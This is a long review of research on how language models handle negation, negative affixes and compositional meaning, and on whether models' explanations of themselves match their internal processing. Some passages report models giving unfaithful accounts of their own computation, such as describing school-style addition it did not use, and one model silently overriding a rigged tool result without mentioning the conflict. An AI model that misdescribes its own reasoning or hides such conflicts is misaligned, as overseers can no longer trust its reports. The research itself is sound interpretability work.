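Yoon and colleagues cite research on people and write that models differ from them, because people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. Zhou and colleagues cite different research to support the idea that the human mind constructs a representation of the negated phrase, as they believe models do.

One of the main sources for the first view is a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues. They recorded the N400, an electrical brain response that is usually larger when a word fits badly with what came before. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* reports that the response was larger for the true sentence "A bee is not a truck" than for the false sentence "A bee is not an insect". *Dogs Cannot Bark* describes the same pattern for "a robin is not a tree" and "a robin is not a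 bird". At this early stage, the brain seems to respond to how well the two nouns go together, whether or not the sentence is true.

This result is compatible with people retrieving the original meaning first, but it doesn't show that they then use that meaning to decide what to exclude. The readers may just have associated bees with insects, which would resemble the shortcut that Zhou and colleagues found, in which "amphibian" triggers "frog" despite the "not".

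An experiment by Kaup and colleagues is better evidence that people represent the situation being denied. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* describes how people read sentences such as "The star is not above the plus" and then saw a picture of two objects. They only had to indicate whether the sentence had mentioned both objects, and it always had. They still answered faster when the picture showed the star above the plus, which made the sentence false. Associations between words can't easily explain this, because the pictures differed in how the objects were arranged. Readers had most likely imagined the star above the plus, although the sentence denied it.

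Zhou and colleagues support the other view partly by citing *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024), which found that "not" weakened the brain's representation of an adjective without turning it into the opposite. In a commentary, *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) explain that people first interpreted the negated adjectives as affirmative, then moved towards the opposite meaning but never quite reached it.

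This only partly supports construction. People did reach a new interpretation, but they did so by revising the original one, as Yoon and colleagues believe people do. Yoon and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that retrieval and revision need not happen strictly one after the other. Stopping short of the opposite is also correct when the negated adjective has a middle ground, as "good" does, so the result might not apply to "not a gas" or "not the capital of Spain".

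In all of these experiments, people responded to phrases or sentences they were given, whereas the models had to produce an answer. Researchers could better assess the claim that models handle negation differently from people by giving people the same questions with very little time to answer, because some of them might also say "Madrid".

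## Whether models' explanations of negative words match their internal processing

An obvious way to find out how a model understands "hopeless" is to ask it. Chatbots usually give a sensible answer, such as "The suffix -less means 'without', so 'hopeless' means 'without hope'." This is a self-explanation, a model's own account of how or why it produced an output. It can be right about the word and still wrong about the model, because a model that receives this question may do any of three things:

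| What the model does | Example | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recites a rule | "-less means 'without'" | Look in a dictionary |
| Predicts its own behaviour | "I would advise against a hopeless plan" | Ask the model about a hopeless plan |
| Reports an internal process | "I recalled the whole word and did not combine its parts" | Measure or change the model's internal vectors |

### Why a correct rule proves so little

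A model can learn to produce the rule for "-less" from dictionaries and many web pages, even if it stores "hopeless" as a whole and never combines "hope" with "-less". Peng and colleagues found that Gemma 2 and Llama 3 differ considerably in how the vectors for a word's pieces relate to the vector for the whole word. Both models would presumably produce the same rule, so the rule can't describe what they do differently.

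Behaviour that follows a rule doesn't show that a model uses that rule. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) examines how models turn adjectives into nouns, as in "availability" and "selfishness". Where the pattern is regular, a rule such as "add -ness to adjectives ending in -ish" makes the same predictions as analogy with similar words. A model might likewise interpret "printerless" by analogy with "paperless", then explain its answer with a rule it had not used.

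In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets out four conditions for genuine introspection. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not merely turn the state into words. Lindsey's example of failing the second condition is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to. A model that explains "hopeless" by saying that "-less" means "without" probably fails that condition too, because changing how it processed the word need not change its explanation.

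As of October 2026, no published study appears to compare models' explanations of negation or negative affixes with measurements of their internal processing, although Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues have traced how several models process "not". Mo and colleagues' study of drug names comes closest, because it found that models rarely mentioned the endings that had influenced their choices. However, none of those endings was negative, and omitting a cause is different from describing a false one. The remaining evidence comes from other tasks.

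### Adding 36 and 59

The best-known mismatch between a model's explanation and its measured processing comes from arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the sum, while others compute its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

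Other models don't seem to use the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their positions on this curve, a method they call the "Clock" algorithm.

Claude's answer can be read more charitably, because "How did you get that?" can also be a request to show that the answer is right, and the school method does this well. A person who knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56 might justify it by adding up sevens. A question about "hopeless" is ambiguous in the same way, since someone who asks how a model understands the word may only want to know what it means.

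The addition case covers one kind of problem and a model from 2024, so it can't show how often models misdescribe their own processing. But it does show that a model can describe a correct, familiar method while using another. The rule that "-less" means "without" is just as familiar, so a model might cite it to explain a word even if it processed the word another way.

### What models know about their own language

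Some researchers believe that a model, with suitable prompting, can draw on internal information that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues call this the privileged access hypothesis. If they are right, a model should describe itself better than an outside observer can. Barez and colleagues cite one negative result, in which models guessed their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they guessed that of other models.

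The closest test to the subject of negative words concerns grammar. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ slightly, with only one grammatical. "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" would be such a pair. They measured each model's preference in two ways:

direct preference = log-probability of sentence 1 − log-probability of sentence 2

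stated preference = log-probability of answering "1" − log-probability of answering "2"

The second measure averages a model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" over both orders of the sentences. If models can report the grammatical information they encode, the two measures should agree.

Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they agreed little beyond that. Song and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose each method is right 85% of the time. They would then agree on 74.5% of pairs by chance:

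0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to about 81%. In models with at least 70 billion parameters, the stated answers were also more accurate than the direct preferences, which would be surprising if the answers just reported those preferences.

Song and colleagues tested whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than they match other models' probabilities. They compared models with very similar ones, such as versions of OLMo trained the same way from different random starting points. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from how similar the models were. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result, even with random strings of words that have no right continuation.

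Comparing a model with a near-twin is a stricter test than comparing it with an unrelated model, but it also makes privileged access harder to detect. If the two assign almost the same probabilities, a model can know little about itself that doesn't also apply to its twin. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also stresses that Song and colleagues' conclusion rests on null results. It suggests that if they are right, a model's explicit knowledge of grammar may be separate from the knowledge it uses to generate text. Knowledge of the rule for *-less* would fit that description well.

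### Predicting their own answers

Models also have trouble predicting what would change their answers. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don’t Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the answer. For example, if a model predicts heart disease for a 60-year-old man, its explanation might be that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135.

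The researchers used simple tables of data, such as patients' ages and blood pressures, and first collected a model's prediction for every case. This let them check whether a change the model proposed altered the prediction and whether a smaller change would have been enough. Without special instructions, the models usually proposed changes that altered the prediction but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they usually proposed one too small to alter the prediction.

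A model's explanation might similarly be that it would have labelled a plan promising if the text had used "excellent" instead of "hopeless". This would probably be true, but it would not show whether the model's answer had depended on the suffix "-less", the base "hope" or the word's gloomy tone.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tests whether a model's explanation of its answer helps another model predict how the first will behave on related inputs. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations improved predictions more for every model family, including Gemma 3, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers.

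The explanations must therefore contain some information about the models that wrote them. But models from different families have different habits and knowledge, so a model's explanation may match its behaviour even if the model has no access to its internal states. The near-twins that Song and colleagues used would be a better comparison. Even a clear advantage over a near-twin would be evidence about the model's behaviour rather than its internal processing, because two models can give the same answers about "hopeless" through different processes.

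### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey's experiments test models' reports of their internal states more directly, because he chooses the state. For example, to get a vector for "all caps", he records a model's internal vectors on text in capital letters and subtracts its vectors on a control text. He then adds the resulting vector to the model's residual stream and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The prompt explains that a thought may be injected but doesn't name the concept, so the model can't answer by reciting something from its training.

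Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best layer and strength. The models in public use made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. They could report an injection before writing anything that might have revealed it to them. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that other details in the answers, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented.

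Naming an injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than detecting the injection, because an injected vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread whether or not it has noticed anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with other models and found that the models could detect an injection but often guessed at the concept. Their most common wrong guess was "apple". They named the concept correctly far less often when the researchers stopped adding the vector during the reply. Similarly, a model that says "without" after a vector for absence is injected may do so only because the vector makes that word more likely.

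Tests of whether a model detects an injected thought may also be flawed, because the injection can make the model more inclined to say yes to other questions too. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest injection in the model's first layer raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when the question had an obvious negative answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

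Llama did much better on tasks where a general tendency to say yes couldn't help. After an injection into one of ten sentences, it picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was made in later layers. The model can evidently use information about an injection, but picking out the affected sentence is far simpler than explaining how it interpreted a sentence.

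The tendency to say yes may not explain the results in larger models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced a path from the injection to the answer. In early layers after the injection, some features respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that normally promote the answer "No". The path is missing from the model before post-training, the stages that turn it into an assistant. Macar and colleagues argue that this is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards yes, but they caution that the mechanism may not apply to other kinds of introspection.

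### Clues in the input

A model could also detect that something is unusual without knowing that the disturbance is internal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding a condition that changed only the prompt, with sentences such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected real injections with few false alarms, but they also reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When asked to choose between a change to the text, a change to their internal states and no change, they couldn't reliably distinguish text changes from internal ones. In the simpler version without these three options, Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported anything.

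Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models predict labels derived from their own internal vectors. In one experiment, the labels came from a probe trained to recognise descriptions of unethical actions. A model could predict these labels by judging the actions, without using any information about its vectors. When the researchers trained the probe on random labels instead, so that judging the actions no longer helped, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label.

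Another experiment labelled examples by how strongly a model's layers favoured what the model had learned in training over a contradictory claim in the prompt. Gemma-3-27B predicted the label correctly 48% of the time, while a simple classifier given only the starting vectors for two names from the example was correct 57% of the time.

The same difficulty would arise with "hopeless". If researchers asked a model whether a feature for absence had been active, the model could say yes because the word ends in "less". A correct answer would count as introspection only if it depended on information that can't be inferred from the text.

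Misleading examples can also affect models' reports. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous draft, asked three open models how they would answer if researchers pushed their internal vectors towards an emotion such as joy. Examples of a different emotion, such as anger, shifted the models' reports towards that emotion, even though the question named joy. The shift was small, at most about 14% of the distance between the two kinds of answer. The evidence is modest because the draft measured the shift by counting shared words. Still, several examples in which "-less" means "without" could similarly distort a model's account when it is then asked about "priceless".

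### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training rewards a model for plausible explanations, whether or not they match its internal processing. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on explanations that researchers could check against internal measurements. One task was to describe which inputs activate a given feature. After a little training, models described their own features better than other models trained for the same task did.

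This advantage may come partly from compatibility. A model can process its own vectors without converting them into another model's format, and Li and colleagues found that explanations were better when the two models were more similar. Singh and colleagues argue that the advantage therefore results from how the models are built and is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. This distinction would matter less to someone who only wants accurate descriptions of features.

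Li and colleagues also acknowledge that training changes the explaining model, so it no longer quite matches the model it describes. The method could still be useful for studying negative affixes. Researchers could train a model on features with well-tested meanings, ask it to describe a feature that responds to "hopeless", and then test that description on "without hope" and "unless".

### Translating internal vectors into text

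In another approach, a second network translates a model's vectors into words. The original model is never asked about itself, so the result is not a self-explanation. The second network often starts as a copy of the original, so its output is easy to mistake for the original model's own explanation.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes activation oracles as models trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. One could give an oracle the vector at the word "hopeless" and ask whether something is missing. An answer of "no" would not settle the question, because a concept may be present in the vector even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

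Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that doesn't require a question. One network turns a vector into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector close to the original. The researchers score the result as:

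variance explained = 1 − average squared error / average squared distance from the mean vector

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description helps no more than always guessing the average vector. The scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8.

Such translations can reveal what a model leaves out of its answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translations suggested that the model had already calculated the answer itself, and a separate analysis of its features supported this.

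However, the descriptions often contain false details. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training only ensures that a description contains enough information to identify a vector, not that it is true. In an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the correct description beat descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time.

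In an explanation of "hopeless", a single false claim could reverse the meaning. "Someone has lost hope" and "someone has found hope" share a topic and most of their words, so either might help to rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to verify individual claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report extensions that reduce false claims. They also found that long training can make the descriptions less useful for some tasks.

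Researchers can test a translation by editing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, rebuilt the vector and pushed the model in the direction of the change. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a push in a random direction. A similar edit could replace "without hope" with "full of hope". However, the method reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it could miss the earlier steps in which the model combines the pieces of a word.

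### A proposed test for "homeless", "fearless" and "priceless"

Nobody appears to have carried out this proposed test, in which researchers would ask a model how it interprets -less in "homeless", "fearless" and "priceless", then check its explanation by changing its internal vectors. For "homeless", the model has to work out which sense of having a home is missing. "Fearless" is usually praise, so it helps to separate absence from an unfavourable tone. "Priceless" conventionally means "extremely valuable", which the rule for -less doesn't predict.

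Researchers would first need a feature that activates on both "homeless" and "without a home", since the "-less" features described earlier have only automatic labels.

For each word, the model would then read a sentence containing it and answer a two-option question, such as whether a priceless painting is worth a great deal or nothing. In a separate step, it would explain how it interpreted the word. It would also rate, from 0 to 100, how much its answer depended on the base and how much on the idea of absence, because an explanation such as "I combined the parts" would be too vague to test without ratings.

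Next, researchers would weaken the base's contribution to the vectors at the word and, in another run, disable the absence feature there. If the model reads "homeless" as one token, they would have to estimate a direction for "home" from other text. For each change, they would calculate:

effect = (lead before − lead after) / lead before

The lead is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Suppose disabling the absence feature reduces the lead from 4 to 1 (75%) for "homeless" and from 4 to 3.8 (5%) for "priceless". The model would seem to use absence for "homeless" and hardly at all for "priceless", so its explanation, if accurate, should give absence a much higher rating for "homeless". Disabling random features of similar strength would show whether the drop in the lead was specific to absence.

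The effect of the base would be harder to interpret, because the model could need "home" even if it had memorised "homeless".

A second model would be given the same sentences and the first model's answers, but no information about the first model's internal processing, and would produce its own ratings. If these matched the measured effects as well as the first model's ratings did, the first model's account would provide no evidence of privileged access. The second model should closely resemble the first where possible, because differences between the models might themselves make its ratings worse.

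The first model could still do better by using general information about its own habits. Researchers could test whether its account depends on its current internal state by disabling the absence feature in half of the trials, without changing the text, and then collecting the ratings. They would disable the feature only at the word in the original sentence, so that the model could still use the idea of absence in its explanation. They should also count only trials in which the model's answer stayed the same, because a changed answer could reveal that the feature was off. If disabling the absence feature lowered the rating for absence, but disabling a random feature did not, the account would depend on the process it describes.

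Three words illustrate the method but are too few to support a conclusion, because a model that guessed would order three effects correctly one time in six. A full version would need dozens of words, including some with the prefixes un- and in-, as well as new words such as "printerless".

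## What the evidence says about compositional meaning

Whether a language model treats "hopeless" compositionally is really three questions, because each of these claims could be true or false:

- English is compositional, so the meanings of "hope" and "-less" and the way they combine fix the meaning of "hopeless".
- The model's answers respect composition, so it uses "hopeless" as the meanings of the parts require.
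- The model builds its internal states compositionally, so it represents "hopeless" by combining a representation of "hope" with one of "-less".

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) defines a compositional language independently of how it is implemented. For models, it distinguishes compositionality that lets researchers reason about a model's behaviour without looking inside it from compositionality that lets them break the model into smaller pieces.

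English could be compositional even if a model's answers were not. An untrained model, for example, answers at random in any language. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) provides a less extreme example. It covers two-step tasks, written g(f(x)), where f might find the opposite of a word and g might translate the result into French. Models that could do both steps separately could not always do them together, and larger models did not reliably close the gap.

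The same study found that models sometimes compute the intermediate result f(x) and sometimes go directly from x to the answer, so a compositional answer alone doesn't show which method the model used.

Failures by models are also not evidence against the claim about English, since a model may have learned English badly. The linguist Barbara Partee doubts that even evidence from people could refute that claim directly. In *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, Partee (2007) calls compositionality a good working principle and treats apparent counterexamples as reasons to look for a better description. Some of those apparent counterexamples are words with negative affixes.

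### Does context refute compositionality?

The difference between a hopeless person, who feels no hope, and a hopeless situation, which offers none, can be turned into an argument:

1. If English is compositional, the meanings of "hope" and "-less" and the way they combine fix the meaning of "hopeless".
2. "Hope", "-less" and the way they combine are the same in "a hopeless person" and "a hopeless situation".
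3. "Hopeless" means different things in the two phrases.
4. Therefore, English is not compositional.

The argument works only if one word has two meanings. The different relations in "homeless" and "childless" would not be enough, because a single rule can give different results for different bases ("home" and "child").

One reply is that the fixed meaning of "-less" contains a variable, the relation R in its formal entry, and context supplies its value. Premise 2 is then true of the words' standing meaning, while premise 3 is true only of what they mean on a particular occasion. The conclusion doesn't follow, because no single sense of "meaning" makes both premises true.

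The danger of this reply is that a hidden variable could rescue compositionality from any counterexample. The reply is more convincing for "-less" than it might be elsewhere, because "have" and "with" also leave the relation open. Some philosophers prefer to weaken the principle of compositionality to allow for radical dependence on context. Briciu objects in *Compositionality in Truth-Conditional Pragmatics* that the weaker principle lacks some of the benefits people wanted from compositionality, including systematic rules for meaning.

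Another reply is that premise 2 is false because the base changes meaning. Linguists call it coercion when a word's meaning shifts to fit the expression around it. "Hope" can mean a feeling, but in "There is hope for the patient" it means something like a reason for that feeling. If "hopeless" uses the first sense for people and the second for situations, one rule gives both readings. The reply works less well for "shoeless". A shoeless child isn't wearing shoes and a shoeless shop window isn't displaying any, but "shoe" means the same thing in both cases.

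The last reply is that speakers store "hopeless" whole, like the idiom "kick the bucket". Premise 1 then fails for "hopeless", because the word has no smaller meaningful parts and composition begins only when it joins other words. This is the natural explanation of "priceless". But speakers would need to store two senses of "hopeless", and the reply doesn't explain how anyone understands "printerless".

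### What each reply predicts for "blickless"

An invented word can distinguish between the replies because nobody already has it in memory. Suppose people learn that a blick is a small lamp that miners wear and hardware shops sell, and then read about "a blickless miner" and "a blickless shop".

| Reply | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Context fills a variable | The miner wears no blick and the shop sells none, while "blick" keeps its meaning | People can't change the relation without examples |
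| The base shifts | The readings differ because "blick" changes, so people should also change their minds about what counts as a blick | People count the same objects as blicks in both cases |
| People store the whole word | People have no meaning to retrieve, so they borrow one from a similar word such as "shoeless", and the first relation they learn tends to stick | People agree at once on a relation that no similar word suggests |

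If people first learned "blickless" from many descriptions of miners who wear no blicks, the storage account predicts that some would take "a blickless shop" to mean one where the staff wear no blicks. The variable account predicts that people would easily switch to reading it as a shop that doesn't sell blicks.

Composition should also work in reverse. Partee points out that people who can guess what a sentence means can "solve" for an unknown word in it. Someone who has never heard of a blick could read "The miner was blickless and couldn't see a thing" and conclude that blicks give light. This works only if the meaning of "-less" is available separately.

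Researchers could give the same tests to a language model. Truong and colleagues used invented words, but they asked only whether each word was negative, and the predicted answer is the same under all three replies.

### Is a fake gun a gun?

Linguists have had a similar but longer argument about privative adjectives such as "fake". "Fake" seems to negate the noun it describes, whereas "-less" in "homeless person" negates only the home, so a homeless person is still a person. In both cases, the question is whether one fixed meaning can produce results that vary from noun to noun.

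Coulson and Fauconnier (1999), in *Fake Guns and Stone Lions*, trace the usual definition to Hans Kamp, for whom an adjective A is privative if "No AN is a N" is necessarily true. In terms of sets, it is:

fake N ∩ N = ∅

The adjective "fake" is privative, meaning that no fake gun is a gun. Partee contrasts this with three other patterns. Carnivorous mammals are exactly the things that are both carnivorous and mammals. Skilful surgeons are all surgeons, but a skilful surgeon who also plays the violin need not be a skilful violinist. An alleged thief may or may not be a thief. She adds that the prefixes "ex-", "pseudo-" and "non-" can also be privative, so an ex-senator is not a senator.

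The definition only requires that a fake gun not be a gun. Bananas meet that requirement too, so the full meaning of "fake" must also account for a fake gun's resemblance to a real one.

Partee came to reject the definition and argued that no adjectives are privative. "Is that gun real or fake?" is a sensible question, but if every gun were real by definition, the answer would be obvious and "real" would add nothing. She proposed that "fake" widens the noun's category, so that "gun" temporarily covers real and fake guns. Fake guns are then a subset of guns in this wider sense, much as skilful surgeons are a subset of surgeons.

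Two principles explain when this happens. People normally interpret the noun first and adjust the adjective to it. But they also try to interpret every description so that some things fit it and others don't. If "gun" covered only real guns, nothing could be a fake gun, so people widen the meaning of "gun". They do the same with "stone lion", since no living lion is made of stone.

Partee's other evidence comes from Polish, where speakers can put some adjectives and their nouns at opposite ends of the sentence. They can do this with the words for "large", "skilful" and "counterfeit", but not with those for "alleged" and "potential". The word for "counterfeit" therefore behaves like an ordinary adjective. Partee acknowledges that the Polish facts are less clear-cut than her examples suggest.

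The proposal may also explain too much. A formal version, *Partee (2010): Privative Adjectives*, defines the wider category as:

gun* = gun ∪ fake gun

Fake guns belong to gun*, the widened meaning of "gun", only because it is defined to include them. Widening "thief" in the same way would make alleged thieves a subset of thieves, so the theory needs an independent limit on how far a noun's meaning can widen. The Polish evidence suggests where that limit lies but doesn't explain why it lies there.

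Del Pinal, in *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality*, instead proposes that a noun's meaning has two components, only the first of which determines what belongs to the category. On his account, interpreting "fake" requires access to the second component, which for "gun" might include what guns look like and what they are for.

All of these theorists keep compositionality. They disagree about whether the noun's meaning changes or was richer than a set of objects from the start. Either account could also apply to "hopeless", so a result that varies with context doesn't by itself refute compositionality.

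### "Homemade cat" and other new combinations

People can't tell from an adjective like "fake" or "counterfeit" alone whether the noun still applies. A fake watch is usually still a watch, but a counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) used this to test whether models can combine meanings. The study used human ratings of 798 adjective-noun pairs, made from 12 adjectives and 102 nouns. Twelve people rated each pair by answering a question such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". The pairs included 180 that never occur in C4, a large collection of web text, and so were probably new to both people and models. People still agreed about many of these 180 pairs.

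The ratings are also evidence against a clearly defined class of privative adjectives. Something homemade is normally still the thing the noun names, as homemade bread is bread, but people were divided about whether a homemade cat is a cat. The dissertation *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs* also concludes that these inferences are not limited to one class of adjectives.

In the first experiment, models read short stories that made the answer clear for 28 of the pairs. For example, a fake crowd is still a crowd if it is made up of paid actors, but probably not if it is made up of painted dummies. Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral did about as well as people. Nearly all the models did as well on new pairs as on common ones, but only six of the 28 pairs were new.

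Ross and colleagues then removed the stories and compared each model's probabilities for the five answers with the spread of human ratings. They measured the difference using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The best model, Llama 3 70B, had an average divergence of 0.17 and did no worse on new pairs. Its divergence was within 0.25, the cut-off for a reasonably human-like result, on 75.3% of all pairs.

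On "homemade cat", the model's divergence was 1.00 because it was confident that a homemade cat is a cat. When it first wrote stories about homemade cats, it described knitted and cardboard ones, and its divergence fell to 0.33. The model evidently encoded the relevant information but didn't use it when answering directly. However, writing stories first made the results worse overall.

A model could also handle new pairs by analogy. It might decide that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf because a counterfeit watch is a watch, without working out what "counterfeit" does to "scarf". Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, tested this with a simple program that stored the human ratings for 279 common pairs and predicted the rest from up to five similar ones. This table gives its best results, where lower is better:

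| | All pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy program | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The analogy program did as well as Llama overall, but only because it could look up the common pairs. It did worse on new pairs. The program's errors also explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's errors, so the two failed on different pairs.

Ross and colleagues also asked 143 people to answer by analogy where they could. The participants found an analogy 56% of the time and usually gave similar ratings to people who had reasoned freely. "Homemade money" was an exception. Most homemade things are what their names suggest, so analogy led people to accept homemade money as money, which people normally don't. The samples were too small for differences on individual pairs to be statistically significant, but this is the kind of case where composition and analogy give different answers.

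"Homemade money" is good evidence that people compose meanings, but it is much less helpful for models, which did worst on this type of pair, where a harmless adjective unexpectedly disqualifies the noun. The case for composition in Llama therefore rests mainly on its lead over the analogy program, 0.17 to 0.25. That program is a weak comparison because it has only 279 examples, while Llama has learned from vastly more text. A richer kind of analogy might close the gap. Ross and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that the model composes meanings.

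### When answers and internal vectors disagree

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared models' answers with their internal vectors on the same tasks. It tested a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a larger model from each of four families: Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2. The models date from 2023 or 2024, and half were built for programming.

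The three tasks test different aspects of composition:

- AddOne asks whether a sentence still follows when an adjective is removed. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested.
- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
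- CompComb asks which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. For "coat", the right answer is "trenchcoat" and not "turncoat", which means a traitor. It has only 45 items.

The AddOne and PLANE scores are weighted F1, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and averages over the possible answers. The CompComb scores are the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
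|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.0 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 18.0 | 33.7 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 78.5 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.5 | 33.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama 7B, tuned | 75.4 | 42.7 | 71.1 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.9 | 33.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.6 | 33.3 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, tuned | 20.9 | 34.6 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.6 | 38.1 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.5 | 33.3 | 77.0 |
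| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 29.6 | 33.3 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8 | 36.8 | 45.2 |

Larger and instruction-tuned models often did worse. But the linear probes that Dhar and colleagues trained on the models' vectors for AddOne and PLANE beat a random baseline in every model family, usually by the widest margin in the middle layers. For CompComb, they checked whether, for example, the vector for "coat" was closer to the one for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat", and the results were again above chance. They conclude that models reliably develop compositional representations but don't consistently turn them into correct answers.

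The repeated scores suggest a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. Suppose half of the right answers in PLANE are "yes" and a model always answers "yes". Half of its "yes" answers are right, and it finds every case where "yes" is correct, so:

F1 for "yes" = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

F1 for "no" = 0

The average is 33.3%, and five of the twelve models have this score. Similarly, a model that always gave the same answer on AddOne would score 78.5% if that answer were right about 85% of the time, and three models have this score. The best AddOne scores may therefore come from models that gave the same answer regardless of the question. If so, Llama 2's fall from 78.0% to 18.0% after tuning could largely reflect a change in its most frequent answer rather than a loss of ability.

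The probes also had an advantage because they could learn from labelled examples what counted as correct in each task, whereas a prompted model had to infer this from the question. A probe could do well on PLANE by learning that the answer is usually "yes" for "red" and "no" for "small", without any information about how the adjective combines with the noun. "Coat" and "trenchcoat" could have similar vectors because they occur in similar texts, even if the model had stored both words whole.

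The results show that a model's vectors can contain more information than its answers reveal, as Zhou and colleagues found for "not", but not that the model produced this information by composition. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use the information.

### What a compositional mechanism for negation would have to do

A mechanism that combined negation with a base would compute:

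meaning of the whole = f(negation, base, context)

A list of memorised words also fits this formula, because it assigns a result to every word on the list. Composition further requires that the operation f be the same for different bases and work on new ones. The result must preserve what the base contributes, so that "not in Asia" and "not in Europe" lead to different answers. The operation must also adjust to context, since "hopeless" means something different when it describes a person than when it describes a situation.

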